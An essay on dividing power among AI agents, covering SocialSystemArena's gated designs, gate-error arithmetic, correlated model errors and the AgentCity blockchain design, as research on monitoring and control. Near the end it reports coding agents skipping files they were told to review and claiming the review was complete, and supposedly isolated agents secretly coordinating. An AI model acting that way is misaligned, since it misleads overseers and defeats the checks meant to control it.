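In SocialSystemArena, a research framework from April 2026, AI agents do office work under rules modelled on seven historical governments. In the Qin-Han, Mongol and Soviet designs, work passes down a chain of agents. In the Athenian design, seven agents vote as citizens, and in the Edo Japanese design, several groups work in parallel. Only the Tang and American designs rely on gates.

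Under China's Tang dynasty, one department drafted edicts, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. The reviewing department is the only gate in the Tang design. The "US Federal" design has five gates in nine stages. The framework's developers compare the two by "gate density", the number of gates divided by the number of stages, which is 0.17 for the Tang design and 0.56 for the American one.

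The developers tested the seven designs, and a single agent working alone, with three language models. In any one run, the same model played every part. The smaller of two benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, had 23 short jobs such as drafting emails and managing calendars. These are some of the average scores out of 100:

| Design | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
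| Tang (one gate) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US Federal (five gates) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Mongol (no gates) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Edo (no gates) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |

No design was best with every model. The Tang design beat the single agent by 57 points with MiniMax, but with Kimi it did no better and processed more than twenty times as much text.

With Kimi, the Tang design got stuck in revision. Rejected plans went back for changes and then returned to the same reviewing agent, which rejected plans up to 15 times in a row. Of the 23 tasks, 18 reached the 32-step limit without approval. The Tang design also did badly with Gemini, but endless revision cannot be the reason, because those tasks took fewer than six steps on average.

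The American design avoided this loop because a rejection at any gate ended the task. It scored zero on 12 tasks with MiniMax, 20 with Kimi and 9 with Gemini. The developers attribute the MiniMax zeros to the gates, and the Tang design never scored zero with that model. But the gates may not explain every zero, because the single agent had no gates and still scored zero on 15 tasks with MiniMax and 18 with Kimi.

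SocialSystemArena has an optional setting that forces a gate to approve after a certain number of rejections. It would end the loop, but it would also reduce the gate's veto to a power to delay, like the king's veto under France's 1791 constitution.

The developers suggest that gate density helps predict when review will fail. Their evidence is thin, because only two designs had gates and the one with the lower density produced the endless loop. The two failures differed because of what happened after a rejection, which gate density does not measure.

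The differences were much smaller on the other benchmark, which had 104 longer tasks. With any one model, the best and worst designs were 8 to 12 points apart. The American design came last with MiniMax and Gemini, at 37.9 and 15.7, but it scored 51.5 with Kimi, higher than the single agent (47.3) and the Tang design (49.5). Each score comes from one run, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

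These results provide little evidence about constitutions, because both benchmarks measured whether agents finished their tasks. Neither tested whether a gate would stop an agent from stealing money or taking over another agent's job. A veto would therefore lower the score if it delayed an email, without raising it if it prevented a theft.

The American design is also simplified, because its workflow ends at the first refusal and leaves out second chances such as a veto override, a new nomination or a reintroduced bill.

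### Five gates in a row

Requiring approval from several gates blocks more bad proposals, but also more sound ones. Suppose a proposal needs the approval of all five gates, and each gate passes 90 per cent of sound proposals and 50 per cent of bad ones.

If the gates' errors are independent, a sound proposal passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and a bad one with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the gates' errors are identical, any proposal that passes the first gate also passes the other four, so 90 per cent of sound proposals and 50 per cent of bad ones get through, the same as with a single gate.

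Real gates probably fall between these extremes. If they acted identically on half of all proposals and independently on the rest, about 75 per cent of sound proposals and 27 per cent of bad ones would pass. Identical gates would score higher on a benchmark that counts only finished work, because they block fewer sound proposals.

Even independent gates are not always worth having. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 proposals are sound. Compared with one gate, five independent gates stop about 47 more bad proposals but also block about 279 more sound ones. The four extra gates are worthwhile only if a bad proposal does at least about six times as much harm as a sound one does good. Moving a pension fund's money might justify them, but adding a meeting to a calendar would not.

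Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at successive levels, with polyarchies, where several units can each approve projects on their own. They thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were the more plausible ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) extends the comparison to committees, which can require any number of votes. The same five gates give very different results under different rules:

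| Rule | Sound proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 90% | 50% |
| All of five independent gates | 59% | 3% |
| At least four of five independent gates | 92% | 19% |
| Any one of five independent gates | Over 99% | 97% |
| All of five gates with identical errors | 90% | 50% |

Requiring four approvals out of five is better than a single gate on both counts, because one mistaken rejection no longer blocks a sound proposal. Tsebelis's point that an extra veto player can only block changes applies when everyone must agree, not when a committee can outvote one of its members. But the committee's advantage also depends on the gates making independent errors, since five gates that always agree give the same result under any voting rule.

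### Whether AI gates share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models often make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that when two models from a collection of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about a third by chance. A developer who puts the most accurate models at every gate may therefore make the gates less independent.

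Using a different model still seems to help in some cases. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7 per cent. But this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from the second reviewer being more capable, rather than from combining different models.

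Pavlíček and colleagues tested separate roles more directly, with a procedure they call a Tribunal. One agent proposes quotations that support or refute a claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. An auditor then judges each quotation without knowing who proposed it or what it was supposed to prove. Ordinary software works out the verdict from the quotations the auditor accepted.

The comparison used 300 claims and gave every procedure the same evidence for each. A single small model judged 186 correctly. Asking that model five times and taking the majority answer raised the number to 196, while replacing the model's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one raised it to 195. The two methods required similar resources. The Tribunal alone judged no more than 164 claims correctly, because it declined to decide almost half of them.

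Separate roles therefore improved accuracy no more than repeated voting did. Replacing the auditor with a model from another family did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable or more independent of the original judge. The experiment covered only one task and a few fairly small models, but it is evidence against assuming that assigning different roles or using a second supplier's model will produce independent judgment. However, the Tribunal records the quotations behind each verdict for a person to inspect, an advantage that the accuracy scores do not measure.

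Shared errors are also hard to notice. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) models nine agents that vote on yes-or-no questions and a more reliable verifier that checks only some of the votes. In 10 per cent of cases, a shared fault makes all nine agents less accurate. If the fault makes each agent wrong 80 per cent of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 7.93 per cent of final verdicts wrong, compared with 9.06 per cent for the same number of random checks.

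If the fault makes each agent wrong 90 per cent of the time, checking the closest votes becomes worse than checking at random, with 9.98 per cent of verdicts wrong against 9.41 per cent. The agents now agree so strongly on the wrong answer that the verifier rarely checks those votes. Choosing the checks by how much error each is expected to remove lowers the error rate to 6.73 per cent, but it requires some idea of how often the agents fail together.

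Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In a simulated society described by Fortune (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude gave 98 per cent approval across 58 proposals. A society that mixed several models had the most disagreement and substantive debate. The proposals in the Claude society may all have been good, but an outsider can learn little about their quality from votes that almost always pass.

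### AgentCity

The most elaborate plan for applying the separation of powers to AI agents is AgentCity, described in April 2026. It is for agents that have different owners and do business over the internet. Agents legislate, software executes and humans adjudicate. A companion working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), argues for dividing the work because an agent in existing systems can plan, carry out and evaluate its own actions, which Ruan calls a "Logic Monopoly". The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the NetX Foundation, which is developing the blockchain that the design would use.

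In AgentCity, agents propose ways to divide a project into tasks, debate them and vote. The winning plan becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that enforces the plan's budget, deadlines and quality standards. Agents then bid for the tasks. Each agent has a human owner, who can lose a deposit if the agent breaks the rules.

The designers claim that the branches are isolated because each can change only its own records. Agents can write contracts for particular projects but cannot alter the constitution or the procedures for making contracts. Unlike Madison's "parchment barriers", a program can block an unauthorised change as well as forbid it.

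AgentCity also contains many checks. An automated constitutional review rejects any approved plan that exceeds its budget or breaks the rules on separation. Monitoring software freezes an agent that departs too far from its usual behaviour, and a final gate blocks outputs that violate the constitution. A panel of humans can freeze or restart operations, punish owners and amend the constitution.

Isolation and checking are compatible here only under Madison's looser reading of separation. A panel that halts a project takes part in executing it, and a panel that amends the constitution takes part in making rules, so the pure doctrine would forbid both. But Madison allowed a branch only a limited share in another's power, and this panel has a large one, since it judges disputes, stops work and can amend the constitution. The agents cannot veto its decisions, although two-thirds of the adjudicators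 can discipline a colleague. The designers have good reason to put humans above the agents they own, but the result is closer to human supremacy than to mutual checking.

The branches are also less separate than their names suggest. Agents that vote on a contract may also bid for work under it, which breaks the pure doctrine's rule on separate personnel. A group of bidders could therefore write a contract to suit their own skills. One agent, the Regulator, supplies evidence for the debates, helps check whether plans comply with the constitution, and polices the bidding. The designers assume that the Regulator and three other "clerks" are trustworthy, and leave them out of their analysis of possible attacks.

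Ruan's companion paper puts more weight on checking beforehand. Adjudicators verify outputs before anyone releases a result or takes an irreversible action, and can refer a case to a higher body. This could prevent harm that a later fine would not repair. But if every output must wait for approval, adjudication can cause the same delays as the other gates.

There is no experimental evidence yet that AgentCity works. Its designers registered 25 predictions before collecting data, but as of April 2026 they had completed only small pilot studies and the main experiment was still running. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a later paper from the same project, describes blockchain infrastructure for agents and does not report the experiment's outcome.

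The experiment will at least test misconduct, which SocialSystemArena did not. It will compare four arrangements of 200 agents, from no rules to the full system. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents will join, five of which will vote as a bloc. These five will submit identical rankings, which makes the bloc as easy as possible to detect.

Even good results would not show whether separation or checking caused them. None of the four arrangements has separate branches without checks, and the full system adds adjudication and financial incentives at the same time. A program with fixed rules also stands in for the human adjudicators, so the experiment cannot show how real people would use their power.

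### What a gate needs besides a separate role

Giving an agent the role of reviewer does not ensure that it does the review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed the review was complete or did not disclose that they had skipped files. The system therefore needs a record of the reviewer's work that the reviewer does not write, such as a log of the files it opened.

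Like the benefits authority's outside checker, a gate needs evidence that the agent under review did not select. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another experiment in which researchers made agents' tools return faulty results. The agents flagged an explicit error in 91 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. In the benefits authority, an appeals system might notice that a family's savings were missing from the file but accept a plausible wrong figure. Access to the family's bank statement would do more to prevent this than another review of the same file.

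The rules must also distinguish a rejection from a crash. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a paper on agents that search for mathematical proofs, attributes a failure of checking to combining two cautious rules. Every checker had to approve a proposal, and an error in a checker counted as a rejection. If five checkers each crashed independently on 5 per cent of proposals, about 23 per cent of proposals would fail even if the checkers never misjudged one. Treating a crash as approval would be dangerous where mistakes could do serious harm, so it would be better to hold the proposal and run the check again.

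Finally, a gate must be able to enforce its decision. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated settlement in which software outside the agents accepted or refused every attempted act. False testimony fed to some agents led them to make 5,455 invalid attempts, and the software refused them all. The protection still worked when a language model replaced the agents' decision-making. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the agents, but the researchers did not test a capable agent trying to get around the software.

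Agents may also bypass a separation of powers by cooperating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated and acted together. Anyone who relies on one agent to check another therefore has to control, or at least monitor, any channels they could use to communicate.
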